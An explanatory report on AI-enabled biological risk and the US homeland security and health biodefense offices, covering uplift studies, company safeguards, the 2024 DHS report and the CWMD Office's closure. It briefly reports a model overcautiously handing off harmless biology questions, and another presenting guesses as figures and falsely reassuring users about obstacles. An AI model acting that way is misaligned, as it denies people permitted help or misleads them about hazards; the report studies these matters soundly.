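# US homeland security and health biodefense offices as partners on AI-enabled biological risk

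## What is AI-enabled biological risk, and which US offices defend against it?

AI-enabled biological risk is the risk that AI systems help people cause serious biological harm, deliberately or by accident. It covers attacks with known disease agents, releases of altered or designed agents, and accidents in laboratory work that nobody would have attempted without AI. In the United States, two departments are mainly responsible for civilian defence against such events. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tries to detect attacks and trace them to a source. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) tracks disease, pays for vaccines and drugs, and runs the medical response. Several of their biodefense offices date from the years after the 2001 anthrax letters, when Congress was focused on terrorists and hostile states rather than AI.

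AI companies, researchers and campaigners who want to reduce the risk need allies in government. These offices are obvious candidates because their purpose is already defensive. Whether they would make good allies depends on the kind and size of the risk AI poses, and on what the offices have the power, skill and money to do about it.

### Two routes to harm

A general-purpose AI model, such as a chatbot or an agent, works across many subjects, including biology. It can help a would-be attacker by explaining a paper, drafting a plan or suggesting why an experiment failed, and as an agent it can do the computer work itself. The main worry is that more people could attempt things that used to require training.

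A biological AI model learns from biological data, such as genetic or protein sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules. The worry with these models is more about how severe the harm could be, since a design model might propose something that evolution has not produced. But the model outputs only a string of letters, and someone still has to build the molecule and test whether it works, so for now this route suits people who already have laboratory skills.

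*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological security (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), treats general-purpose AI models and biological models separately. The distinction is useful in practice because companies run most of the leading general-purpose models on their own servers, where they can watch what users ask and refuse to answer, while biological models often come from academic groups that publish them for anyone to download.

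The best-known result on the design route comes from Stanford University, where scientists used a biological model to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and then made them. *Scientists unveil first AI-designed virus* (Weber, 2026) reports 16 new viruses. They threaten only the bacterium *E. coli* and are more than 90% similar to known bacteriophages, according to *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* (Pappas). The model was not trained on viruses that infect plants or animals. But these precautions were largely voluntary, and the model is open source, so other researchers have already adapted it to other tasks.

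A biology blogger who writes as eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, thinks that the press made too much of this. The comparison on offer is with a language model that someone trains further on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then prompts with that poem's opening line. Out comes a garbled Ancient Mariner, which is poor evidence that the machine can write poetry. (eukaryote would still like the research to stop.)

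This is a fair point about what the model did in 2025, but it doesn't show what the next one will do. Allison Berke of the research institute RAND told Pappas that nobody knows whether a model needs data on a particular dangerous virus to re-create it, or could work it out from viral genomes in general. Nor does anyone know how long it would take to get from early signs of design ability to full design ability. The two routes could also merge. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, expects that future agents might coach non-experts through biological design.

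### How much people gain from AI

Researchers measure the general-purpose route by *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with their other resources, usually an internet search. The results of two studies from February 2026 seem hard to reconcile.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people solved problems at a computer with and without AI. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots, and "dual-use" knowledge can be used for good or harm.) Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy, and they alternated between working with AI and without it. Another 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were about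 four times as accurate as those with the internet alone (4.16 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI scored higher than experts on three of the four test sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher on their own than when novices used them.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Most of the team works at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks of four-hour sessions to teach themselves a set of tasks that model how a virologist makes a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. They randomly assigned participants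 to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the misuse filters off. Staff gave no technical help, and the people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

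That result is less certain than it looks, because far fewer people finished than forecasters had predicted (27% with AI and 12% without). With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. AI did seem to help somewhat. People who had it did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the team monitored. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a mild hindrance) to 2.62.

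The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing figures like the 4.16 from written tests and the 1.4 from laboratory trials, because the two methods measure different things. The gap between them therefore does not show that most of AI's help on written tests is lost in the laboratory. It is safe enough to conclude only that a good written answer does not guarantee a good laboratory result.

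### The sceptics' case, and the trouble with it

The strongest sceptical argument starts from that gap. Making a weapon takes a long chain of physical steps, most of which go wrong for beginners because they lack *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people pick up by doing and find hard to write down. A chatbot supplies text, which was already easy to get. The Active Site trial was easier than real life because it provided a fully equipped laboratory, didn't require participants to obtain materials, and split the work into separate tasks. Even so, nine out of 153 people completed the core of the work.

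SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, published two replies in the autumn of 2026. For one of them, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks with RAND researchers. One task began with choosing which pieces of DNA to join and by what method, which takes no manual skill. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with the right pieces, and 12 of them (21%) completed the task. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces. Judged by what people used in their last attempt, only 29 had a combination and a method that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41%. Lack of manual skill may therefore explain fewer of the failures than the original count suggested.

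Bad advice held people back as well as clumsy pipetting, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. This matters because each new model improves the advice people get but not their manual skill. The 41% is an upper estimate, though, because the 29 people who chose the right pieces may have been more careful workers, and how the others would have done with those pieces can't be known.

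The other reply, from Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, is that laboratory skills should not all be treated as one kind of skill. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to run a protocol from start to finish takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years. They argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only the skills at the easy end of this range.

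That last claim matters a lot, and the Active Site results are mixed evidence for it. More than half of the people without AI learned to keep cells alive and growing, a skill the researchers had expected to be hard to acquire without a mentor. But nearly everyone failed to complete the whole sequence in eight weeks, though perhaps eight months would have been enough.

### Newer models and different users

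All of this evidence concerns models from mid-2025, which are now several generations old. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. Most of the evidence on newer models comes from the companies that make them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the fullest account of AI-enabled biological risk, using two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of chemical or biological weapon and use it. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-class experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Out of caution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as past the lower threshold, but it judges that the model falls short of the higher one.

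Biology experts who tried to plan catastrophes with the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. It got scale wrong by factors of ten, presented guesses as if they were figures, and reassured users about obstacles until they challenged it. Users who knew enough to push back caught these errors more often, and those who did not carried them forward. This supports the sceptics about beginners but is less reassuring about people with training. In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, biologists with no special knowledge of plant disease worked with AI specialists, and graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of teams that included plant-disease experts.

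Other developers publish weaker evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's model or Kimi K3, a competitor's. This design measures what Reflection's model adds when Kimi K3 is already available, which is a sensible question for a company to ask before a release. But the trial included no laboratory work, and Reflection notes that the result is not statistically significant.

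How much AI helps therefore depends on who is using it. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a person acting alone gains mainly information and troubleshooting, and still has to do the physical work. An organised group can put the same information to use by pooling skills and equipment. An insider at a laboratory already has access and can get around the checks. States gain least relative to what they can already do, but because they have specialist staff and advanced facilities, a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms than a large one for an amateur. A defence designed around the lone novice would miss much of the risk from these other actors.

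### What the AI companies do about it

AI companies have acted before the question is settled. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI executives expected coming models to soon reach the "high" risk class in the company's safety framework, and that the company stepped up its testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as more cautious about dual-use subjects with users OpenAI flagged as potentially high risk.

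Anthropic offers its top model in two versions. Claude Fable is open to the public and has strong biology safeguards, while Claude Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards, which vetted biomedical organisations can apply to use. Anthropic kept this arrangement in its November release (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). When a biology question triggers Fable's safeguards, a less capable model takes over the conversation. This frustrated many people with harmless questions about their lab results, and in August Anthropic announced a change that cut these handovers by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained off limits, Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic also rewards people who report ways around the safeguards, monitors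 for misuse, and protects the model against theft. With these measures, it considers the remaining risk of catastrophe low but not negligible.

These are private decisions, and a company can quickly tighten or loosen them. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, objected that the company had blocked them voluntarily, without legal guardrails. This is slightly overstated, since Anthropic maintains its risk framework partly to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and European rules, but the objection explains why people look to the federal government.

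### The defenders

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues divide the national task into stages: prevention, detection, attribution (working out who was responsible), response and resilience. No single office covers every stage, and the table shows the main civilian offices involved. CWMD stands for Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction. NBACC is the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center at Fort Detrick, Maryland. ASPR is the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, which includes BARDA, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority. CDC is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and NIH is the National Institutes of Health.

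| Office | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS: former CWMD Office | Threat assessments; training and equipment for local agencies | Alerts from BioWatch, which samples city air for a short list of agents | Little direct role |
| DHS: Science and Technology Directorate | Research on detectors and on how agents spread | Scientific advice to responders | Research on decontamination |
| DHS: NBACC | High-containment study of dangerous agents | Analysis of samples | Forensic evidence on where an agent came from |
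| HHS: ASPR | Planning, hospital preparedness, the national stockpile | Coordination of the federal medical response | Restocking; help for health services to recover |
| HHS: BARDA | Money for late-stage development of medical countermeasures | Faster development and purchase | Support for follow-up studies of approved products |
| HHS: CDC | Disease tracking; rules for laboratories that hold listed pathogens | Laboratory confirmation, case tracking, public guidance | Investigation of how the disease spread |
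| HHS: NIH | Research on pathogens and the body's defences | Clinical trials | Research on lasting effects |

A medical countermeasure is a vaccine, drug, diagnostic test or device for use in a health emergency. The FBI, the Pentagon and the Department of Agriculture also have roles in biodefense, as does the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a countermeasure may be sold.

Most of these defenses, such as air samplers and vaccines, work the same way whether or not AI contributed to an attack, provided that they were designed for the agent involved. Much of the table is therefore useful against AI-enabled threats even if the staff of these offices don't understand AI. None of these offices exists to stop AI models from helping attackers in the first place. The federal body that tests AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department.

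### Why some offices last and others do not

A federal office needs two kinds of law. An *authorization* creates the office or sets out its duties and powers. An *appropriation* gives it money, normally for one fiscal year, which begins on 1 October. Different committees of Congress write the two, and they may not agree. Congress can authorize a programme without ever funding it, and it often keeps funding programmes after their authorization of spending has expired.

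Congress seldom finishes its appropriations on time. It usually then passes a *continuing resolution*, a stopgap that funds agencies for weeks or months at roughly the previous year's rate and generally forbids new programmes. An office asked to take on a new kind of threat may therefore have to wait for a full-year budget to start, even if its officials are willing. If Congress doesn't pass the stopgap either, the office shuts down, except for staff whose work protects life or property.

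A *sunset date* is harsher because the law ends an office or power on that date unless Congress acts to renew it. The CWMD Office had a sunset date for years before Congress dissolved the office in 2026 and dispersed its functions within DHS.

An office can also lose capacity while the law authorizing it stays in force. In March 2025, HHS announced that it would cut its staff from 82,000 to 62,000 and its divisions from 28 to 15 (Feller, 2025, *Moving Backward on Biodefense?*). Former officials told Feller that such cuts weaken preparation for both natural outbreaks and deliberate attacks. One expert on strategic weapons feared a loss of institutional memory, which later funding cannot quickly restore.

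### Who wants a partner, and how to judge one

The groups that might approach these offices have different goals, and there are more of them than outsiders tend to assume. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) lists more than twenty groups that work on AI and biosecurity or fund such work, including university centres, think tanks, DNA-screening bodies and AI companies.

AI laboratories want threat information above all. Knowing what real weapons programmes struggled with helps them judge whether a model's answer is dangerous, but much of that knowledge is classified. They may also want tests with official approval. Safety researchers want money and laboratory access. A trial like Active Site's is expensive, and its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, a body that the large AI companies set up. The funders had no authority over the design, but public money would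 remove any question of industry influence. Advocates such as Gounder want rules that bind every developer. Legislators who draft such rules want someone inside government to tell them what would work, and many of them worry about stifling useful research. Berke told Pappas that lawmakers seem to be waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before they act. All of these people would like someone inside government to raise the subject in discussions they are not part of.

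An office can be sympathetic and still be no use. Five tests help to tell the difference.

*Mandate* means whether the threat is part of the office's job. A programme that samples air has a mandate to detect attacks but not to evaluate chatbots, even if its staff are interested in them.

*Legal authority* covers what the office can require other people to do. CDC can stop a laboratory from holding certain pathogens. Many other biodefense offices can only advise, share information or sign contracts. The difference matters where safety depends on voluntary measures, such as AI companies' filters and the checks that many firms run on orders for synthetic DNA.

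*Technical capacity* is the staff's ability to tell strong evidence from weak. A computer-based test, a panel of experts and a laboratory trial have led to quite different assessments of the same risk, and officials who don't understand why will tend to believe whoever briefed them most recently.

*Money* covers both the size of an office's budget and how freely the office can spend it. A large budget that Congress has reserved for anthrax vaccine does little against a threat that nobody has identified yet.

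*Durability* is whether the office will still exist, with its powers and experienced staff, when a partner needs it. Some of the evidence is public: when the office's authorization expires, how often it has relied on stopgap funding, and how many of its senior staff have left in the past two years.

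## What did the 2024 DHS report on AI and biological threats recommend?

In 2024 the CWMD Office wrote a report for President Biden on how AI might help people make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It is the best record of how DHS responded when a president asked it directly about AI-enabled biological risk.

### The order behind the report

Biden asked for the report in Executive Order 14110 on AI, issued on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to produce CBRN weapons and how AI might help to counter them. The secretary had to consult the Department of Energy, the White House science office, AI companies, academics and outside testers of AI models. The report had to identify the types of model that might pose a risk and recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing"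 their training, release and use, including requirements for safety tests.

Other agencies received related tasks:

- Commerce had to make companies report on their largest models and on the results of safety tests, including tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain. The reporting threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training for most models but 10²³, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.
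- The Pentagon had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies.
- Energy had to build tools for testing whether models could produce biological and other threats.
- Agencies had to review their own data for material that could help someone train an AI system to assist with CBRN weapons.
- The White House science office had to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and DHS had to stress-test the screening.

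DHS therefore had an advisory role, while Commerce had the tasks that imposed obligations on private companies. In *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, analysts at Georgetown University's CSET welcomed the biological provisions but asked how anyone would measure the risk. Existing rules on dangerous pathogen research did not properly define how much risk was too much, so it was unclear what standard the experts would use to compare the danger with and without AI.

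The office finished the report on time. DHS (2024) announced on 29 April that it was with the president, but at first released only a fact sheet. MeriTalk reported that the full 24 pages came out in late June. In FedScoop's *DHS official*, an interview from that spring, Mary Ellen Callahan, who then led the office, said her staff had spoken to think tanks, academics and all the major AI developers. She said they concentrated on chemical and biological weapons partly because the Department of Energy was writing a separate classified report on nuclear threats, and partly because a lot of chemistry and biology is on the open internet, where AI models can learn from it, while nuclear research is often on closed networks.

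### What the office found

The main finding was that AI lowers the barriers to entry. Public AI tools could help a malicious person learn what goes into a chemical or biological weapon and how to develop and deliver it, according to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). Access to a laboratory remained an obstacle, but the office worried that an attacker might anonymously make parts of a weapon using a *cloud lab*, an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely.

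The office also thought that existing biological and chemical security rules, and their enforcement, had known limitations. Combined with wider use of AI, these limitations could make dangerous research results more likely, whether intended or not. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, no overarching law covered AI research and development, and responsibility for AI was spread across agencies, which made it harder to share information. Companies each had their own approach to safety, and some had better access than others to people who understood CBRN weapons.

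According to Axios' *DHS* (2024), the office saw defensive uses for AI in tracing an attack to its source, monitoring compliance with weapons treaties and spotting signs of an attack before it happened. Callahan told Nover, in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, that her staff already used AI to refine their detection algorithms and to search for information that might point to a biological threat. But the office reported that some chemical and biological models failed often, made things up or relied on doubtful data. Those faults would hinder an attacker, but they are also a problem for a health department deciding whether an alarm is real.

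The evidence for the main finding was thin, though this was hardly the office's fault, since it had few good trials to draw on. It relied on consultation and does not appear to have run any trials of its own. In a RAND exercise from late 2023, teams planned biological attacks with and without a chatbot. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that the chatbot made no statistically significant difference to the plans' viability. Callahan's own measure was informal. She told FedScoop that people were comparing ChatGPT to an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder and expected a graduate student to follow.

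The office was making a forecast, which has so far been more accurate about written tasks than about laboratory work. Callahan estimated that the danger of AI-generated designs becoming physical threats was three to five years away, between 2027 and 2029.

### What it recommended

The office proposed a standard framework for AI developers to use when releasing models. Outsiders would test each model before release, partly by *red teaming* (trying to make it do something harmful), and there would be a system for reporting hazards discovered afterwards. The proposal built on voluntary commitments companies had made to the White House in 2023. The office also wanted the government to support "granular release practices" for source code and model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. "Granular" seems to mean deciding piece by piece what to publish, instead of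 publishing everything or nothing. Companies would also need to guard against the theft or leakage of weights, for example by training staff to recognise insider threats.

The office wanted the government to write a standard set of test questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". FedScoop found it unclear what this would entail. Recommending thresholds does not settle the hard parts, which are where to set them and what should happen to a model that crosses them. A more practical companion proposal was for government experts to teach model testers about high-risk materials and how attackers might spread them, provided that the testers passed background checks or held security clearances.

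Another proposal was a *safe harbor* for people who report dangers. Callahan told Nover that it would combine a habit among laboratory staff and suppliers of reporting anything that looked wrong with legal protection for those who did, including researchers who had accidentally created a new threat. Such researchers have a strong reason to keep quiet, so the protection might bring out information that no inspector would find. But DHS could not grant it alone, because the Justice Department decides whom to prosecute and a federal office cannot cancel other people's right to sue. Callahan accepted that the legal protection "may need regulation", and it would probably also need an act of Congress.

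The office wanted criteria for removing or protecting sensitive scientific data in public databases that AI developers might use for training, such as genetic sequence data linked to how harmful a pathogen or toxin is. Callahan thought it would be very hard to protect what was already online. She saw more promise in paywalled specialist databases, whose owners could check who their customers were and what they wanted.

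Callahan also told Nover that the contents of a model concerned her more than whether its weights were open. A later case suggests that these two concerns are hard to separate. The developers of Evo 1, a biological AI model, left some viral data out of its training but published its weights. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that other researchers then trained the model on the missing data, which made it significantly better at predicting traits such as virulence. Leaving data out therefore gives lasting protection only if the data are hard to find elsewhere or the developer keeps control of the weights.

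Several recommendations concerned the step from computer to laboratory. The report recommended that providers of high-risk tools, such as software for designing biological molecules, check their customers more carefully. It also recommended more oversight of who can use remotely controlled laboratories, and that biological laboratories consider appointing someone to oversee what the office called the "digital-to-physical frontier". These were among the better ideas, because they apply when an attacker needs something physical, whichever AI model supplied the advice.

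Most of the other recommendations were for the government itself. The office recommended that agencies agree on what to classify, add AI to the plan for carrying out the National Biodefense Strategy, and cover AI when they share CBRN threat information with state, local and tribal officials. It also recommended that a federal body, which it did not name, educate policymakers, scientists and the public.

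### Why it asked for no new powers

The order had asked for advice on regulation, but Callahan told Nover that her office was not seeking new authorities or regulations "in the first instance". She argued that rules on AI tend to react to past problems. She preferred to start with voluntary commitments and existing law, such as export controls, limits on foreign investment, intellectual property and criminal law. If gaps appeared, the office might reconsider.

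Relying on existing laws has some merit, because detailed rules written around the chatbots of early 2024 would have dated quickly. But some of those laws are poorly suited to the task. Callahan suggested that intellectual property law might help against someone who used copyrighted material to create a biological threat, but a copyright claim is unlikely to deter a person planning mass murder. She also said that companies might face civil penalties for breaking their voluntary commitments, without naming the law that would impose them. She thought the spread of authority across the government could be a strength because it offered several ways to attack a problem, although her office's own report had described the same arrangement as an obstacle.

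DHS could have carried out only a few of the recommendations alone, such as briefing local officials, training testers and including AI in its own threat assessments. It had no power to order companies to test their models, make database operators check their customers or protect scientists from prosecution. A department spokesperson told Nextgov that the office would explore how to implement the recommendations through existing coordination groups and work led by the White House, so much of the plan depended on continued White House interest.

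### What became of the recommendations

Biden followed up in October 2024 with a national security memorandum, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024). In it, he directed the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test whether AI models could help people develop biological and chemical weapons, and to write voluntary standards for publishing computational models in biology and chemistry. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025 but left the memorandum in place. The table tracks the main recommendations from that point and draws mostly on Sherwood-Randall and colleagues' August 2026 review.

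| Recommendation | Who would have to act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release; hazard reports afterwards | Companies, or Congress for a binding rule | Partly adopted by others. California requires reports of serious incidents, and New York requires large developers to disclose their testing procedures. Federal testing is voluntary. |
| Standard test questions and danger thresholds | Federal testers | Overtaken. NIST received the testing task, and companies set their own thresholds. |
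| Careful release of code and weights | Developers; NIST for standards | Rare in biology. Of about 370 biological models, fewer than 3% came with published accounts of any safeguards. |
| Protection of weights against theft | Companies; Commerce for exports | Partly adopted. California requires large developers to have cybersecurity protections. Commerce dropped a planned export rule on weights. |
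| Limits on sensitive biological data | Database owners, funders, Congress | Not adopted federally. Academics and a congressional commission have proposed their own versions. |
| Customer checks for specialist tools | Companies, or Congress | Adopted voluntarily by some developers. OpenAI limits its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to vetted users. |
| Oversight of remotely run laboratories | Congress | Not adopted. Access to automated laboratories has no specific legal limits. |
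| Safe harbor for people who report dangers | Justice Department and Congress | Apparently dropped. |
| AI in the national biodefense plan | White House | Apparently not done. The 2022 strategy was still the latest in August 2026. |
| AI in threat briefings for local officials | DHS | Uncertain, since Congress has dispersed the CWMD Office's functions. |

The order had only required DHS to produce a report, which DHS had done before the revocation, and nothing in it obliged anyone to follow the report's advice. The revocation removed the tasks around the report, including Commerce's reporting rules, and much of the White House's reason to pursue the subject. About 30 people had worked on biological security at the White House by the end of Biden's term. Trump's administration cut that team, and at times nobody there worked on biosecurity alone, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump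 administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which relays reporting by The Washington Post.

The new administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also acknowledged that AI might soon help people develop biological weapons, and recommended that the government test leading models for this risk. A White House official told the Post that the administration had been working on biosecurity policy for more than a year. But the plan was not binding, and in March 2026 the White House proposed national AI legislation with no safeguards against biological risk.

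In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. This resembles the early testing the CWMD Office had wanted, but it covers only cybersecurity. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, their colleague Theo Bearman urged the government to consider biological and other CBRN capabilities when deciding which models to cover. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

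The recommendations that came closest to becoming law did so in the states. California's 2025 act requires large developers to report incidents that pose an imminent threat within 24 hours and other serious incidents within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These state measures may not last, because the White House has asked Congress to override state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

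In October 2026, Raj Panjabi, a former top White House biosecurity official, was still calling for clear triggers for government action. He also argued in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) that voluntary safeguards are not enough. The CWMD Office's danger thresholds could have become such triggers if someone had defined them and attached consequences. The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require DHS to assess how terrorists might use generative AI, including for biological weapons. That would put a task like the one from 2023 into law, so a new president could not cancel it alone, but DHS would still need other agencies or Congress to act on most of its findings.

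## Why was the DHS Countering WMD Office closed, and where did its work go?

DHS formed the CWMD Office in December 2017 from a nuclear detection office and most of a health office. Congress wrote the office into law a year later, with an end date. In April 2026, Congress allowed DHS to dismantle it. Its functions and their funding went to seven other parts of the department.

### A merger of two unlike offices

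The older half of the Countering WMD Office was the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, created in 2005. It tried to stop anyone smuggling a nuclear device or radioactive material into the country, largely by developing and buying radiation detectors for ports, border crossings and cities. The other half came from the Office of Health Affairs, created in 2007. Its doctors and public health specialists advised the secretary, and it ran BioWatch and the National Biosurveillance Integration Center, which combines data from many agencies to give early warning of outbreaks.

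The argument for merging the offices was that DHS, unlike other departments, had no single office for countering weapons of mass destruction. A police chief or state health official might have to deal with several DHS offices about related threats. The Obama administration had proposed a similar merger before the first Trump administration carried this one out.

In December 2018 the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Act gave the new office a legal basis and put it under an assistant secretary appointed by the president. The act also included a five-year sunset, which fell on 21 December 2023. A sunset is supposed to make Congress check whether an office is working, but it also helps the office's opponents, who only have to delay a renewal bill.

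DHS began to undo the merger before that date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026), Congress has used DHS's annual spending law since fiscal 2007 to stop the department from reorganising itself without permission, but made an exception in fiscal 2022 for some of the CWMD Office's functions. That year DHS moved its chief medical officer and related health work into a new Office of Health Security. BioWatch and the biosurveillance center stayed in the CWMD Office.

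### The missed deadline

Members of both parties backed bills to keep the CWMD Office going, and one Senate proposal would also have written the Office of Health Security into law. But an objection in the Senate kept an extension from passing before the December 2023 deadline. The Senate usually handles minor extensions by unanimous consent, without debate or a recorded vote, so a single senator can block one by objecting. Overcoming an objection takes days of floor time, which leaders seldom give to a small office just before Christmas.

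Congress then kept the office open through temporary extensions tied to spending laws. The office was operating under one of these extensions when it delivered its AI report to President Biden, four months after the office's original end date. The report's recommendations would have taken years to carry out, and it was unclear whether the office would exist that long.

Other DHS programmes have fared worse than the CWMD Office, which kept its staff and budget while it waited. The department's authority to enforce security standards at high-risk chemical plants expired in 2023. It was still lapsed three years later, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), and the committee agreed to consolidate the remaining chemical security funding.

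Pressure on the office grew in 2025. In March, Congress funded DHS for the rest of the fiscal year through a continuing resolution, mostly on the terms it had set for 2024. The Congressional Research Service notes that a full-year resolution comes without the usual explanatory statement, in which Congress tells a department how to use its money. The office therefore had no new guidance. The new administration was also cutting staff across the government through paid resignation offers and layoffs.

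The administration's fiscal 2026 budget request, sent to Congress in May 2025, proposed dismantling the office and moving its functions and resources elsewhere in DHS, which gave its staff good reason to look for other jobs.

### How Congress closed it

Congress took almost a year to act on the request. Lapses in funding shut the department down for 122 days in fiscal 2026. The last shutdown, from 14 February to 30 April, was the longest in history. The spending law that ended it also allowed DHS to close the office.

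The closure depended on three provisions working together:

- *Permission.* Section 872 of the Homeland Security Act lets the secretary move functions between parts of the department, but Congress normally forbids DHS to spend money on using that power. Section 513 of Congress' *Public Law 119–86* (2026) repeats the ban and then makes an exception for the functions of the CWMD Office.
- *Destinations.* The exception applies only if DHS sends the functions where a table in the law's explanatory statement says they should go. Section 513 also lets the secretary move money that the office had received in earlier years.
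- *Money.* The law has no appropriation for the office itself. The same funding lines now appear in the budgets of other parts of DHS.

Section 513 permits the closure but does not require it, although the office could hardly have continued without an appropriation. The exception is also narrow, so DHS would have to go back to Congress to send the biosurveillance center somewhere the table does not list, or to redistribute the work again a year later.

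### Where the work went

The table is in the explanatory statement, published as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*. The table has 20 funding lines, some of which are combined below. FEMA is the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

| New home | Work | Fiscal 2026 funding, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary | CBRN risk assessment and detection architecture | 33.2 |
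| Office of the Secretary | National Biosurveillance Integration Center | 24.0 |
| FEMA | Biological Support Program | 83.7 |
| FEMA | Mission, capability and operational support | 79.0 |
| FEMA | Securing the Cities, which helps large cities detect nuclear and radioactive material | 34.5 |
| FEMA | Training, exercises and readiness | 19.6 |
| Science and Technology Directorate | Research, technical forensics, development of detectors, and support for this work | 54.4 |
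| Customs and Border Protection | Radiation monitors at ports and other detection equipment | 42.1 |
| Coast Guard, Transportation Security Administration and Secret Service | Portable and handheld detectors | 4.6 |
| **Total** | | **374.9** |

FEMA received $216.7 million, or 58% of the money. Its largest new budget line is the Biological Support Program, which pays for BioWatch. The Office of the Secretary received much less money but more of the planning and analysis. That work includes detection architecture, which is the overall plan for which detectors the country needs and where they should go, and risk assessment, which compares CBRN threats so that officials can decide which to prepare for first.

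Two of the 20 lines, the Biological Support Program and the biosurveillance center, are plainly biological. Together they come to $107.7 million, or 29% of the total. That is a minimum, because some lines cover several kinds of weapon. At least $76 million is clearly for nuclear and radiological work, such as the port monitors and Securing the Cities. The remaining $191 million or so, slightly more than half the total, is under labels too general to divide by type of weapon, including risk assessment, training, research and FEMA's support costs.

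None of the lines mentions AI. The team that received the CBRN risk assessment work is probably best placed to write a successor to the 2024 report. It is in the Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans, within the Office of the Secretary. A policy office close to the secretary is a reasonable place to study a threat that involves many parts of the department, and $33.2 million is a decent sum for analysis, although it also has to cover detection planning. But the team no longer belongs to an organisation that also runs detection programmes and trains local officials, so it will have to ask other parts of DHS to act on its findings.

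### A coordinator in place of an office

To reduce the risk that scattering the functions would leave nobody in charge, Congress used the explanatory statement to direct the secretary to appoint a department-wide lead coordinator for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. The coordinator must belong to the Senior Executive Service, the top level of the civil service, which includes career officials and some political appointees. DHS must pay for the post out of the transferred money.

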